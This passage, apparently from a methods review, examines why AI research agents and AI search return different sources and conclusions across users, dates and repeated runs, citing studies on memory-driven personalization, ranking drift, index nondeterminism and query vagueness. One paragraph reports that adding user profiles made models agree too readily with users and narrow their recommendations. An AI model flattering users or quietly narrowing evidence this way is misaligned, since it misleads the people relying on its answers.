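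The memory about distrust moved the balance 0.123 to the right and increased the share of answers that cited the misleading article by 6.3 percentage points, although some of those answers may have criticized it. Most of the increase came from Opus 5.5, which cited these articles in 24% of answers without the memory and 54% with it. The three GPT models never cited them. This is the least certain of the main results, because a second statistical method, applied only to the Claude models, could not rule out zero effect.

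The houseplant memory had no effect on average, so simply having a memory doesn't explain the results. Individual models varied more. The houseplant memory moved Opus 5.5 to the right by 0.133, not much less than the 0.173 for the memory about distrust, so that model's political shift may have little to do with the memory's content.

Because the search results were fixed, the experiment measured only the choice of sources. A live agent could also search for the preferred publisher by name, which might make the total effect larger. The effect might be smaller in a commercial product, where the preference would be one memory among dozens rather than a single sentence placed just before the question. The study also used election news, so the 33-point effect may not apply to a medical review, although a memory such as "the user likes to read *The Lancet*" might well have some effect there.

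### Real users' accounts

*The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) compared the answers that 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users received when they pasted the same 13 prompts into their own accounts. The researchers also sent the prompts through the APIs to the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, without any user history.

On all nine prompts that asked for recommendations, the answers real users received varied more than the API's. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla in 93% of API answers but only 35% of answers to real users. Answers to factual questions also varied. On one medical multiple-choice question, the models gave each of the four possible answers to at least one user's account.

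The researchers deliberately chose factual questions on which the API's answers already varied, so answers to most factual questions would probably vary less. Some of the gap may come from the chat products, which have their own standing instructions, rather than from the individual users. A comparison with new accounts in the same products would have separated the two. The study did not look at which sources the models used, and both models are now old. Still, the study suggests that a test through an API can greatly understate how much answers differ between people.

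### The case for personalization

A doctor who treats elderly patients and a student writing an essay need different reports on melatonin. Li, Jia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Personalized Deep Research* that generic reports tend to be redundant for experts and too dense for novices. Their system builds a profile from the user's files, splits the question into subquestions that suit the profile, and searches both the user's own documents and public sources. One component decides whether the system needs to search further.

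Some benchmarks treat a good fit to the user as part of a report's quality. Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Personalized Deep Research*, created PDR-Bench, which pairs 50 research tasks with the profiles of 25 volunteers. Each task goes with five profiles, which gives 250 combinations. A report's overall score is the average of three scores out of ten:

- Personalization is how well the report matches the user's goals and preferences, including its content and presentation.
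- Quality covers depth, logic and clarity.
- Reliability is the average of two measures: how often the cited pages support the report's claims, and how many of its claims have citations.

None of these scores measures whether the report represents all the available evidence. A melatonin report that cited only favorable trials could get a perfect reliability score if it described them accurately. The average can also hide weak sourcing. OAgents, an open-source system, scored 6.64 overall and Gemini-2.5-Pro Deep Research scored 6.58, even though the pages OAgents cited supported only about 38% of the claims it cited them for, compared with 84% for Gemini.

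Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, tested personalization with real researchers. Their system, MyScholarQA, infers a profile from papers the user chooses. When the user asks a question, it proposes actions, such as focusing on a particular method, which the user can edit or reject. The approved actions help determine the search terms and the content of the report.

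In a test on simulated users, reports from MyScholarQA, a personalized research system, covered 91.4% of the points that a good answer should include, compared with 88.9% for the unpersonalized system it was built on. This may be partly because MyScholarQA generates several search terms where the original generates one. In interviews, 21 computer science researchers were satisfied with 73% of the profile statements, proposed actions and report content they judged.

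Of the participants' complaints about the proposed actions, 43.8% were that an action was too narrow and would have limited what the report covered, which was the most common problem. Another 23.6% were about actions that strayed from the question. The researchers then asked four language models to predict which outputs the participants would dislike, and none did better than always guessing the most common answer. This is a reason to doubt benchmarks such as PDR-Bench that use language models to score personalization, because a model may not detect when a report has become too narrow for its user.

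### Which adaptations change the evidence

Personalization that affects only the writing does not harm a review's evidence. For example, an agent can explain "sleep onset latency" to a student but not to a sleep researcher while drawing on the same trials. But Li and colleagues want the depth and breadth of the search to depend on the user's expertise too, so a beginner might get a report that is easier to read but based on less evidence.

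Changes of scope are acceptable if the user knows about them. A geriatrician may want only trials on people over 65, and a review can list that restriction among its inclusion criteria. But if an agent infers the same restriction from an old conversation and doesn't mention it, readers will take a conclusion about older people as a conclusion about everyone. A useful test is whether the reviewer would be willing to state the adaptation in the methods section, as they would for "randomized trials only" but not for "sources that a Republican would like".

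There is some evidence that personal information narrows answers even when users haven't asked for it. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested 13 models with and without a user profile and memories of earlier conversations. In one test, they combined 50 invented users with 100 requests for advice and pooled the models' answers into a list of about 20 options per request. They marked the options that would be useful to each user and counted how many of those the models recommended. They also tested whether models brought irrelevant personal details into their answers or agreed too readily with the user.

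Adding personal information made all three problems worse, by an average of 41.7% for narrowing, 45.9% for irrelevant details and 61.7% for excessive agreement. The tests covered general advice and factual questions, not literature searches. But one could test whether a personalized agent misses relevant trials in the same way the researchers measured narrowing, against a pool of all the useful options.

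### Controlling for personalization

A reviewer who wants others to be able to repeat a search should remove what the agent can learn about the user, or else record it:

- **Turn memory off.** In ChatGPT this stops saved memories from entering the queries. People can also use its web search without signing in. In Google's AI Mode, the user should disconnect Gmail and Google Photos.
- **Start a fresh session for each run.** Otherwise the agent may take search terms from earlier messages in the conversation.
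- **Fix the declared location and the network location.** Setting only the first would leave Gemini's sources dependent on the country from which the request came, and setting only the second would leave ChatGPT's API using its American default. The reviewer should record both.
- **Put any necessary personal context in the question.** If the review is for clinicians who treat older patients, the question should include that.

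Yoon and Lee (2026) automate the last of these in *Personalized Deep Research Query Refinement with Graph-Scaffolded Evidence Grounding*. Their system checks the user's profile and memories, asks the user about anything important that is missing, and writes a more specific research request, which it gives to an ordinary research agent. They wanted to personalize agents whose inner workings they cannot change. The method also helps with reproducibility, because the personal details are all in a written request that another researcher can read, edit and submit again.

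These controls don't make a search neutral, since a reviewer who always searches from the United States may get a similar set of American sources every time. To find out how much location matters for a question, the reviewer can run the search twice from the usual country and twice from another, then calculate the localization index. The same comparison with memory on and off would measure the effect of memory. Both comparisons should count studies, not websites.

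## Repeating the same search

A reviewer can turn memory off, fix the location and reuse the exact query, and still get different sources the next time. The engine may have changed in the meantime (ranking drift), or the results may vary by chance (retrieval nondeterminism). The reviewer can account for chance variation by running the search several times and pooling the results, but after drift the earlier results may be permanently lost unless someone saved them.

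Researchers have measured both by sending one query again after intervals ranging from minutes to three months.

### Why the interval matters

Suppose a melatonin trial appears in an AI service's answer today but not next week. The service may have stopped using the trial, or it may still use the trial but not cite it every time. Mehri, Mehrbod and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO*, separate these possibilities with a simple model. At any moment a service has a set of sources that it might cite for a question, and each source in the set has a probability π of appearing in a given answer. If a source appears in one answer, the chance that it also appears in a second answer at the same moment is therefore π. The chance that it appears in an answer some days later is

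π × (the probability that it is still in the set)

Someone who sends the question once a day can observe only the product of two rates: the share of sources available that day and the share of answers in which an available source appears. Mehri and colleagues simulated two services with the same product. In the first, each source in the set appeared in 60% of answers, and the set changed slowly. In the second, a random fifth of the set was also missing each day, and each remaining source appeared in 75% of answers, so the overall rate was again 60% (0.75 × 0.8). With one request a day the two services were indistinguishable, because 56% of sources reappeared the next day in both. A second request on the same day distinguished them, because 60% of sources reappeared in the first service and 75% in the second.

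Back-to-back repeats measure nondeterminism because the index and the ranking have had almost no time to change. Differences between repeats a month apart reflect the same nondeterminism plus any drift, so a researcher needs at least two requests on each date to tell how much is drift. Back-to-back repeats can understate nondeterminism if the service returns a stored answer.

Repeating a search a few times gives little information about any single source. A trial missing from the answers to three identical requests could still appear in as many as 63% of answers, at the 95% confidence level. Mehri and colleagues run a company that sells citation measurements, but these results are mathematical and don't depend on the company's data.

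### Minutes to a day

Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, sent yes-or-no questions to five AI search services and repeated them five minutes and 24 hours later. They set the temperature to zero where the service allowed it, and a language model labeled each answer affirmative, negative or mixed. Depending on the service, the label had changed for 9% to 27% of questions after five minutes and for 10% to 28% after 24 hours. Nearly all of the instability was present after five minutes, so drift can explain very little of it.

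For example, Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its ordinary results, correctly answered no when asked whether the Spanish province of Soria borders Navarre. Five minutes later, and again the next day, they answered yes.

The figures are rough. AI Overviews have no temperature setting, so the two reported sets of runs for them were presumably done the same way, yet 17% of labels changed within five minutes in one set and 11% in the other. Some changes may also be labeling mistakes. GPT-4o with optional search, which had the lowest rate, usually cited no web pages, so its changes come mostly from randomness in the model.

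Researchers have to compare the sources as well as the answers to find out whether the search or the model causes the variation. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, did this for Reddit Answers, a service that searches Reddit and summarizes what people wrote there. They turned posts from 20 Reddit communities into 10,000 queries and ran the set three times in a row, so repeats of a query were about five hours apart. They did not wait days between repeats because new posts and votes would have changed the index, though it could still change slightly in five hours.

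For queries from large communities, 41.8% of pairs of runs returned exactly the same posts, while the other pairs had a median Jaccard overlap of only 0.26. The two answers had nearly identical wording in 89.6% of the pairs with identical posts, but in only one of the 8,657 pairs with different posts. Goyal and colleagues conclude that the search, rather than the model, causes almost all of the variation. They say the service generates a new answer for each request, but the same pattern would appear if it sometimes returned a stored answer.

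Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026), in *Don't Measure Once*, found that when a prompt was repeated, the overlap in sources was about the same on the same day as on consecutive days. They sent 32 German-language prompts on consumer subjects, such as phone contracts and sporting goods, to ChatGPT, Gemini, Google AI Mode and Perplexity. From January to March 2026 they sent the prompts about once a day, and the average overlap between the sources on consecutive days was 0.34 to 0.42, depending on the subject. When they sent each prompt up to ten times within 24 hours, the overlap was 0.32 to 0.43.

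Schulte and colleagues attribute most of the same-day variation to the language model. Their data can't confirm this, because they recorded the sources each answer cited but not the search results. The search was responsible for the variation on Reddit Answers. The cause is harder to identify in a chatbot because its model writes the search queries, so randomness in the model can also change the search results.

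Same-day overlap averaged 0.23 for ChatGPT and about 0.5 for Gemini. Some prompts scored above 0.8 and others below 0.2, so a service's average is a poor guide to the overlap for any one question.

Tannenbaum (2026), in *Scoring With the Engine*, found a similar level of change from one day to the next. For 15 commercial prompts on ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, the overlap between the pages cited on June 5 and June 6, 2026 was 0.33. The results for June 4 and June 5 were identical, so comparing only those two days would have made the services look perfectly stable. Tannenbaum suspected that the match came from stored results and excluded that pair of days.

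All of these tests repeated a single question and answer. Whole research runs are much less consistent. In *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* (2026), ten identical requests to a commercial research agent produced reports whose citations had a median overlap of just over 0.01.

### A week to three months

The developers of one research agent tested ordinary Google search, without a chatbot. They sampled 100 queries of the kind an agent sends to its search tool and compared how much the results differed between two searches made almost at once and between two made about a week apart.

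| | Almost at once | One week apart |
|---|---|---|
| Shared results in the top three | 2.53 | 2.04 |
| Shared results in the top ten | 7.67 | 6.01 |
| Top-ten results in the same position | 5.64 | 2.93 |

When the same search was repeated after a week, about four of the top ten results were different, but more than two differed even with no wait. More than half of the apparent drift was therefore nondeterminism. An agent that opened the top three results would find about one new page after a week. The sample is small, but it shows that the same query can return different results.

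Mehri and colleagues ran 100 queries three times a day on six days in July 2026 to measure drift in AI Overviews. About 66% of the pages cited in one answer appeared again in another answer to the same query that day. After eight days the overlap was 48%, but only one pair of dates was that far apart. Sources from the first of those dates differed unusually from those of every other day, no matter how close the days were. Accounting for this reduced the estimated daily decline in overlap by two-thirds.

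More queries would not have solved the problem, because an update to the engine on one of the dates can affect every query at once. In their simulation, 95% confidence intervals that ignored this effect contained the true value 76% of the time with 25 queries but only 16% of the time with 1,600, because the larger samples gave narrower intervals around an estimate that was still wrong. A study of drift needs many dates as well as many queries.

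Of the pages that appeared on each of the first three days, 82% also appeared on the last day, compared with 15% of pages that had appeared on only one of the three. Repeating a search a few times can therefore show which pages are likely to keep appearing, though these may not have the best evidence.

Kirsten and colleagues repeated their queries after about two months. The overlap between the two rounds was 0.45 for ordinary Google results and 0.18 for AI Overviews, while the range of topics in the results stayed about the same.

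In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) waited the longest between searches. They searched for 2,000 questions from each of two trivia collections, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, and repeated the searches about three months later. The overlap between the old and new top three results was 0.30 for TriviaQA and 0.24 for HotpotQA when order counted. It was 0.47 and 0.40 when order was ignored, so some of the change was the same pages moving up or down.

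The next table puts these results on one scale where possible. The figures for the top ten Google results and the eight-day test of AI Overviews are converted from the share of results that reappeared, assuming both lists are the same length.

| Search | Overlap on the same day | Overlap later | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, top ten, 100 agent queries | 0.62 | 0.43 | One week |
| AI Overviews, in Mehri and colleagues | 0.50 | 0.31 | Eight days |
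| Google's ordinary results, in Kirsten and colleagues | Not measured | 0.45 | Two months |
| AI Overviews, in Kirsten and colleagues | Not measured | 0.18 | Two months |
| Google, top three, in Badshah and colleagues | Not measured | 0.40 to 0.47 | Three months |

The studies with the longest intervals have no same-day baseline, so they show how much the results changed but not how much of the change was drift. Their queries also differ. Although the numbers are close, the table doesn't establish that ordinary Google results change as much in a week as in two or three months.

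### Why the results change

Google has acknowledged that index updates and ranking changes cause drift. Its staggered updates and live experiments, which are also documented, could make two simultaneous searches differ. But outsiders cannot see which data center or experiment produced a particular page of results, so they can only infer that these mechanisms explain the two or three results out of ten that differed between simultaneous searches.

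AI search adds another reason that repeating a question can return different sources. Google says that AI Overviews and AI Mode may split a question into several related searches, which it calls query fan-out. If the service searches for "melatonin dose adults" one time and "melatonin side effects" the next, the sources will differ even if the index and the ranking have not changed. Mehri and colleagues point out that outsiders usually can't see all of these searches, so they can't tell a change in the searches from a change in the results.

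Researchers also often blame approximate nearest-neighbor search, a fast way of finding documents with a similar meaning. The system first converts each document into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that documents with similar meanings have similar numbers. It converts the query in the same way and looks for the documents whose numbers are closest. Comparing the query with every document would take too long in a large collection, so the system takes a shortcut. A common one is HNSW, short for hierarchical navigable small world, which works roughly like this:

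1. Before any searches, the system links each document to some of its nearest neighbors, which creates a network called a graph.
2. When a query arrives, the system starts at one document in the graph and checks the documents linked to it.
3. It moves to documents that are closer to the query and checks their links in turn.
4. When it can't find anything closer, it stops and returns the closest documents it has found.

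This can miss a good match, such as a melatonin trial that none of the documents along the way links to. Searches of two graphs that link the same documents differently can therefore miss different trials.

A graph can differ from one build to the next when a computer uses many processor threads to build it. The threads take turns changing a document's links, and *ParlayANN* (2023) explains that their order can vary, which produces a different graph each time. The paper warns that this can be a serious problem for databases that keep several copies. If an engine built each copy separately, two identical searches run at the same time could use different graphs and return different results. *Modular and Efficient Approximate Nearest Neighbors Search with Vectorium and kANNolo* (2026) describes a parallel method that avoids this by building an identical index every time from the same settings.

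Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *Exact and Deterministic Patch Descriptor Retrieval via Hierarchical Normalization* (2026) claims that indexes like HNSW make the results of a query vary. In *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems* (2025), Wang, Tallent and colleagues tested this by building each type of index five times from the same documents and running the same queries. The results were identical every time, even when they divided the documents among four machines. However, they had fixed the number of threads and the random seeds (the starting values for a computer's random choices). Approximate search is therefore repeatable if its operator controls these conditions. Commercial search companies don't publish enough detail to show whether they do, so it is also an inference that approximate search contributes to the variation in their results.

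The experiments by Wang, Tallent and colleagues are better evidence about drift. The researchers added 1,980 documents to an index of 7,920 and repeated 100 queries. On average, new documents displaced about 20% of the original top 50 results, and the rest stayed in the same relative order. The new documents made up 20% of the enlarged index, so an exact search would have produced about the same turnover.

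Changing the ranking method had a larger effect. When Wang, Tallent and colleagues ran the same queries with three different embedding models, using an exact search of 5,000 documents, any two models shared only 43% to 54% of their top 50 results. An engine that replaced its embedding model could therefore change about half of its top results, even if the pages it indexed stayed the same. Commercial engines combine many other signals, so the effect there could be smaller.

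### From changed pages to changed conclusions

Changes in the sources matter most to a review when they change its conclusion. Badshah and colleagues tested this with a system in which one language model judges whether another answered a trivia question correctly. If the judge is unsure, it receives the top three search results and tries again. If it is still unsure, it gives no verdict. The researchers used questions with known answers to set how confident the judge had to be, so that no more than a chosen share of its verdicts would be wrong.

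They kept these settings and gave the judge the new search results from three months later. With a limit of 20%, its error rate went from 16% to 15% on TriviaQA and stayed at 18% on HotpotQA, and it gave verdicts on almost the same share of questions. Search results had raised the judge's accuracy from 71% to 84% on TriviaQA and from 58% to 76% on HotpotQA. Although the pages changed a lot, the new ones were about as good as the old ones.

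This is good evidence that drift need not reduce the overall quality of what a search finds. But the error rate is an average over many questions, and it would have stayed the same if 100 verdicts had changed from right to wrong and 100 from wrong to right. Badshah and colleagues do not report how many individual verdicts changed. A reviewer usually has only one question, so a stable average helps little if the answer to that question changes.

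Trivia is also an easy case. Many pages give the same answer to a settled question, so it hardly matters which three the judge reads. Pages disagree on contested questions. Kirsten and colleagues labeled the top ten Google results for each of their yes-or-no questions and found that all ten agreed on only 16% of the questions. Suppose six of ten results say that melatonin works and four say that it doesn't, and an agent reads three of the ten at random. In a third of runs, at least two of the three will say that melatonin doesn't work.

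Narrow questions may be vulnerable for a similar reason. If only two trials have tested a dose, a search that misses one could change the conclusion. Reddit Answers was less repeatable for queries from small communities, where 24.6% of pairs of runs returned identical posts, compared with 41.8% for large ones. Searches on specialized subjects may also be less repeatable in other systems, although nobody has tested this for medical literature.

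The correct answer to a fast-moving question can change, so a search that always returned the same pages would be a problem. After the boxer Ricky Hatton died in September 2025, GPT-4o with optional search reported that he was alive, because it lacked recent information. A new melatonin trial or a retraction should likewise change search results. Badshah and colleagues accept that their error limit holds only while new evidence is about as reliable as the old, and that otherwise they would have to recalibrate the system.

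A reviewer can't recalibrate in the same way, because the correct answer to the review question is unknown. They can instead run the search at least twice on each of several dates and draw a separate conclusion from each run. If the conclusions differ between runs on the same date, chance alone can change the answer, and the reviewer should pool the results of many runs. If the conclusions agree on each date but differ between dates, the reviewer should check which documents are new and whether they justify the change.

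## Repeating a whole research run

Two runs of a research agent on the same question can differ because the search results changed or because the language model made different choices. Both causes probably contributed when a commercial agent produced ten reports that shared almost no citations.

To isolate the model's contribution to variation, Zhai and colleagues kept the search results as stable as they could. They used You.com's search API, which is designed to return the same results for identical queries, and finished within 50 hours so that the index had little time to change. Because their figures exclude ranking drift, a live agent would probably vary more.

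### Measuring the difference between runs

Zhai and colleagues model an agent as a loop of queries, summaries and updates to a list of findings. To compare runs, they take the answer, the findings and the URLs of the cited pages from each final report. A language model breaks each report into single facts, such as "the trial tested a 3 mg dose", and then groups facts from different reports that mean the same thing.

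The difference between two runs is

variation = 1 − |A ∩ B| / √(|A| × |B|)

Here A and B are the sources the two runs cite, or the findings they report. Suppose two runs on melatonin cite four sources each, and two of the sources appear in both. The variation score is 1 − 2/√(4 × 4), or 0.5. When the lists are the same length, the score is the share of one report's sources that are missing from the other. It ranges from 0 for identical lists to 1 for lists with nothing in common. With more than two runs, the researchers average the score over every pair. For answers, the score is the share of pairs of runs that gave different answers.

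These scores are not on the same scale as Jaccard overlap, which is 2/6, or 0.33, in the melatonin example. Both measures penalize a difference in the number of sources cited. If one run cites four sources and another cites the same four plus twelve more, the variation is 0.5, even though the runs don't contradict each other.

Zhai and colleagues chose this formula because it equals a statistical variance, and statisticians have a rule for splitting a variance into parts:

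V(Xₜ₊₁) = V(E[Xₜ₊₁ | Xₜ]) + E[Δquery + Δsummary + Δupdate]

Xₜ is the list of findings after round t, V is the variance and E is an average. The first term is variation carried over from earlier rounds. The second is new variation from the current round's query, summary and update. Calculating these terms exactly would mean averaging over everything the agent might do next, which is impractical, so the researchers estimated their importance by experiment.

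### Where the variation enters

They built an agent on a small open model, Qwen3-30B, and ran it ten times on each of 20 questions with known answers. They set the temperature to zero for most of the process and raised it to 0.5 or 1 for one of three kinds of step, either in a single round (the first, second or third) or in all three. This gave 24 combinations. The table shows results averaged over the three kinds of step and the two temperatures.

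| Where the randomness was added | Variation in answers | Variation in findings | Variation in citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Second round | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Third round | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| All three rounds | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.55 |

Randomness in the first round alone caused almost as much variation as randomness in all three. The researchers do not report a test with every step at temperature zero, so some of the variation in the third-round row might have appeared even at that setting.

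Randomness in the update step, where the agent reasons about what it has learned, added the most variation. The average variation score for findings was 0.81 with randomness in this step, compared with 0.74 for the queries and 0.72 for the summaries. These gaps are small for a test with 20 questions, so the effect of timing is better supported. The extra randomness did not reliably make the answers more accurate.

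Across all 24 combinations, findings varied much more than citations (0.76 versus 0.44). Zhai and colleagues conclude that the agent found fairly consistent sources but drew different findings from them. Part of the gap may come from the method. A typical report contained about 90 findings but only six or seven citations, and two runs can easily pick different details from the same page. The language model that groups the findings may also count two wordings of one fact as two facts.

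The commercial agent showed the opposite pattern. According to *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, the agent's ten reports had a median Jaccard overlap of about 0.12 for the organizations, AI models and other entities they named, but just over 0.01 for citations. On the same scale, the scores from Zhai and colleagues convert to roughly 0.14 for findings and 0.39 for citations, so the two studies found similar overlap in content but very different overlap in sources.

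The questions may explain this. One example from Zhai and colleagues is in which year the number of secondary school students fell most, according to a set of annual reports. Few pages contain the answer, so most runs will cite the same ones. Hundreds of pages might support a general report on a broad subject. A literature review is closer to the broad report, but the commercial test used a single prompt, so other subjects could give quite different figures.

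### Why temperature zero is not enough

Setting the temperature to zero did not make answers more repeatable when Zhai and colleagues tested a larger model, Qwen3-235B, through a hosting company's API. Two runs gave different answers 70% of the time at temperature zero and 62% of the time at temperature one. Findings and citations varied by about the same amount at both settings.

The cause is the rounding that can change a model's next word. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds the second 4, so the total is 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that to 1,010.

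Thinking Machines Lab, quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), found that a model's outputs for identical requests vary mainly because the server processes requests in batches of changing size, which the user cannot control. Many engineers had blamed parallel processing, in which the order of the sums depends on which processor finishes first. The Lab rejected this explanation because a model's calculations usually contain no step where that order matters.

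Operators can fix the problem by keeping the order of the sums the same for every batch size, but this slows the model down. The Lab reported a slowdown of 61.5%. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version for SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, with an average slowdown of about 34%. This version also lets the user fix the random seed for each request, so that answers repeat even above temperature zero. A reviewer who runs an open model on their own machines could use this method, but someone who uses a commercial research agent depends on the company to offer it.

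A tiny difference can change the outcome of a long task. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) compares repeated runs of coding agents at temperature zero. In one pair, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task. Repeated runs of a research agent could diverge in the same way if one starts with a narrow query and another with a broad one.

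### Making an agent more consistent

Since temperature didn't help with a hosted model, Zhai and colleagues changed how the agent works. They tested two methods on 20 questions from a harder collection, DeepSearchQA, again with ten runs per question:

- **Structured output.** Instead of writing freely, the model fills in a fixed form when it summarizes a page or updates its findings. The form for updates has fields for established facts, open questions, next searches, and contradictions or uncertainties.
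- **Agreed queries.** In the early rounds, the model proposes several independent sets of queries, and the agent runs only those that appear in every set. If the sets have nothing in common, it runs the first set. The number of sets falls to one in later rounds, because early variation matters most.

| Method | Accuracy | Variation in answers | Variation in findings | Variation in citations | Average variation |
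|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.24 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Structured output | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Agreed queries | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Both methods | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

Average variation fell from 0.69 to 0.47, a drop of about a third. The paper describes this as a 22% reduction, but the drop is 22 points. Two runs of the improved agent still gave different answers 38% of the time.

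Agreed queries hardly changed the citations on their own, but they helped when the researchers combined them with structured output. In a literature review, a reviewer who runs only agreed queries may miss an obscure melatonin trial that a query from a single attempt would have found. A reviewer who wants complete coverage might run every proposed query instead.

An agent can also be consistent without being accurate, because it can make the same mistake on every run. Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA* scores agents on repeated runs of general research and reasoning tasks. An agent that got 20% of the tasks right had a consistency score of 0.70, while one that got 74.7% right scored 0.63.

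### How many runs are enough

Researchers need more runs to detect smaller differences. Bjarnason and colleagues tested every combination of three models, two agent programs and two temperatures ten times on 500 coding tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent. A two-point improvement reported from a single run may therefore be due to chance.

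They calculate that detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs of each agent and a one-point improvement takes 36. These figures match the standard formula

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the score between runs, typically 1.5 points in their data, and δ is the improvement. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. Halving the improvement quadruples the number of runs.

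The same formula gives a rough check on the remedies that Zhai and colleagues tested. Scores on 20 questions are about five times as noisy as scores on 500, which would put σ near 7.5 points. Detecting their 12-point gain in accuracy would then take about seven runs, and they did ten. The gain is probably real for those 20 questions, but more runs on the same questions can't show whether it would hold for others.

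An agent's average score can also stay steady while its results on individual questions change a lot. One of the coding agents solved 34.4% of tasks on average, and that figure varied by only about 1.5 points between runs. But it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts and only 15.5% in all five, so more than a third of the tasks had mixed results.

*TaxoBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can find research papers and sort them into an expert's categories, also reports average scores that were steady across runs. When the researchers gave 12 models the papers directly and ran each three times, the standard deviations of the scores were at most 0.43 points on one measure and 2.07 on another. Scores varied more when agents had to find the papers themselves, but the agents' ranking stayed broadly the same.

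Conclusions can change between runs even when an agent doesn't search. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents analyzed simulated financial data and decided whether it showed that returns were predictable. For three recent models, two runs on the same data reached different conclusions 12% to 20% of the time. For Qwen3-32B, an older open model, the rate calculated from the published figures is about 47%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Zhai and colleagues mainly tested a model from the same family as Qwen3-32B, so agents built on current models may vary less than theirs did.

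For a single review question, the reviewer mainly needs to know whether the agent sometimes reaches a different conclusion. Suppose that in four runs out of five, it reports that melatonin works. There is a 51% chance that three runs would all report this, and the reviewer would think the result was stable. The reviewer would need 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the other conclusion at least once. Collecting all the relevant sources can take even more runs. The commercial agent was still naming new entities in its tenth report.

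### Academic search tools

Most of these tests used general research agents, but people who write literature reviews often use tools that search only academic papers. AI2 Paper Finder, from the Allen Institute for AI, and the commercial service Undermind use a language model to broaden a query, fetch papers and rank them by relevance. Tay (2026), in *FORCE2026 comes to SMU*, asked whether a colleague who runs the same search on such a tool would find the same papers.

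Aaron Tay and Dong Danping, of the Singapore Management University library, presented preliminary results from a test of repeated searches at the FORCE2026 conference on June 4, 2026. According to the program entry, *Does Agentic Deep Search Converge?* (2026), they planned to run the same search several times and measure the overlap in the top results and in the papers the tool marked as relevant. They would then repeat the test with synonyms and paraphrases of the query.

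The two do not appear to have published the results. The program lists Paper Finder and Undermind, but Tay writes in a later post, *What a year of testing & thinking about AI academic search*, that the study covered Undermind and Consensus, another commercial tool. He describes the results as "interestingly wrong" and plans to write about them. Until he does, readers mostly have to infer how repeatable these tools are from how they work.

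Tay explains in *From Fixed Search Workflows to Agentic Academic Search* that early versions of Paper Finder, Undermind and Consensus ran a fixed sequence of steps for every query. Newer features, such as Undermind's Projects and Elicit's Research Agents, let the model decide which tools to use and in what order. Tay considers fixed sequences easier to audit, because an agent may take a different path each time without the user noticing. Fixed sequences should also leave fewer points where runs can diverge, although the model can still judge the same paper relevant in one run and irrelevant in the next.

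Someone who repeats a Boolean search can see at once whether the number of matching records has changed. Tay points out that tools that rank papers by similarity of meaning, or judge them one by one, have no such count. To check for changes, the reviewer has to save the full list of papers and compare it with the list from the next run.

### Vague and reworded questions

Two people who want the same information rarely ask for it in the same words. The wording could matter a lot, because the agent bases its first query on the user's question, and variation in the first round has the largest effect on the final report.

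Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied questions that leave out information. They first looked at how three junior researchers used DR Tulu, an open research agent, over two weeks. The participants rewrote their questions until they got a satisfactory answer, which produced 203 pairs of first and final questions. In 176 pairs, the final question added information. Of the first questions in those pairs, 45% lacked the scope, such as the population or period, 37% lacked a precise technical term, and 33% lacked a preference about the answer, such as which criteria to use for a comparison.

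The researchers then used a language model to remove these details from questions in three existing benchmarks. They gave the complete and incomplete versions to three agents: DR Tulu, Tongyi DeepResearch, and GPT-5.4 with search tools. Another model scored each answer by how well it met the needs expressed in the complete question.

Removing all three kinds of detail from the questions lowered the scores by 26% to 65%, depending on the agent and benchmark. Removing only the scope or the technical terms usually lowered them significantly too, while removing preferences mattered less. But the cited pages supported the claims about as often as before. For DR Tulu, they did so 50% of the time with the complete questions and 51% with the vaguest ones. For GPT-5.4, the rates were 71% and 69%, which was not a significant change. A reader could therefore check every citation without noticing that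 the report had answered a different question.

For example, one question asked about the benefits and risks of inhaling tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, after a tonsillectomy. When the question didn't mention surgery, DR Tulu wrote mostly about patients who were coughing up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Similarly, an agent asked only whether melatonin helps people sleep might report on jet lag or children with autism.

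Wen and colleagues also found that, with vaguer questions, the agents switched between aspects of the subject more often and narrowed their searches less. More of the words in their queries did not come from the question, earlier queries or the pages they had read, which suggests that the model filled the gaps from its training. All three agents retrieved more new documents, but they used what they had read no more than before when writing later queries.

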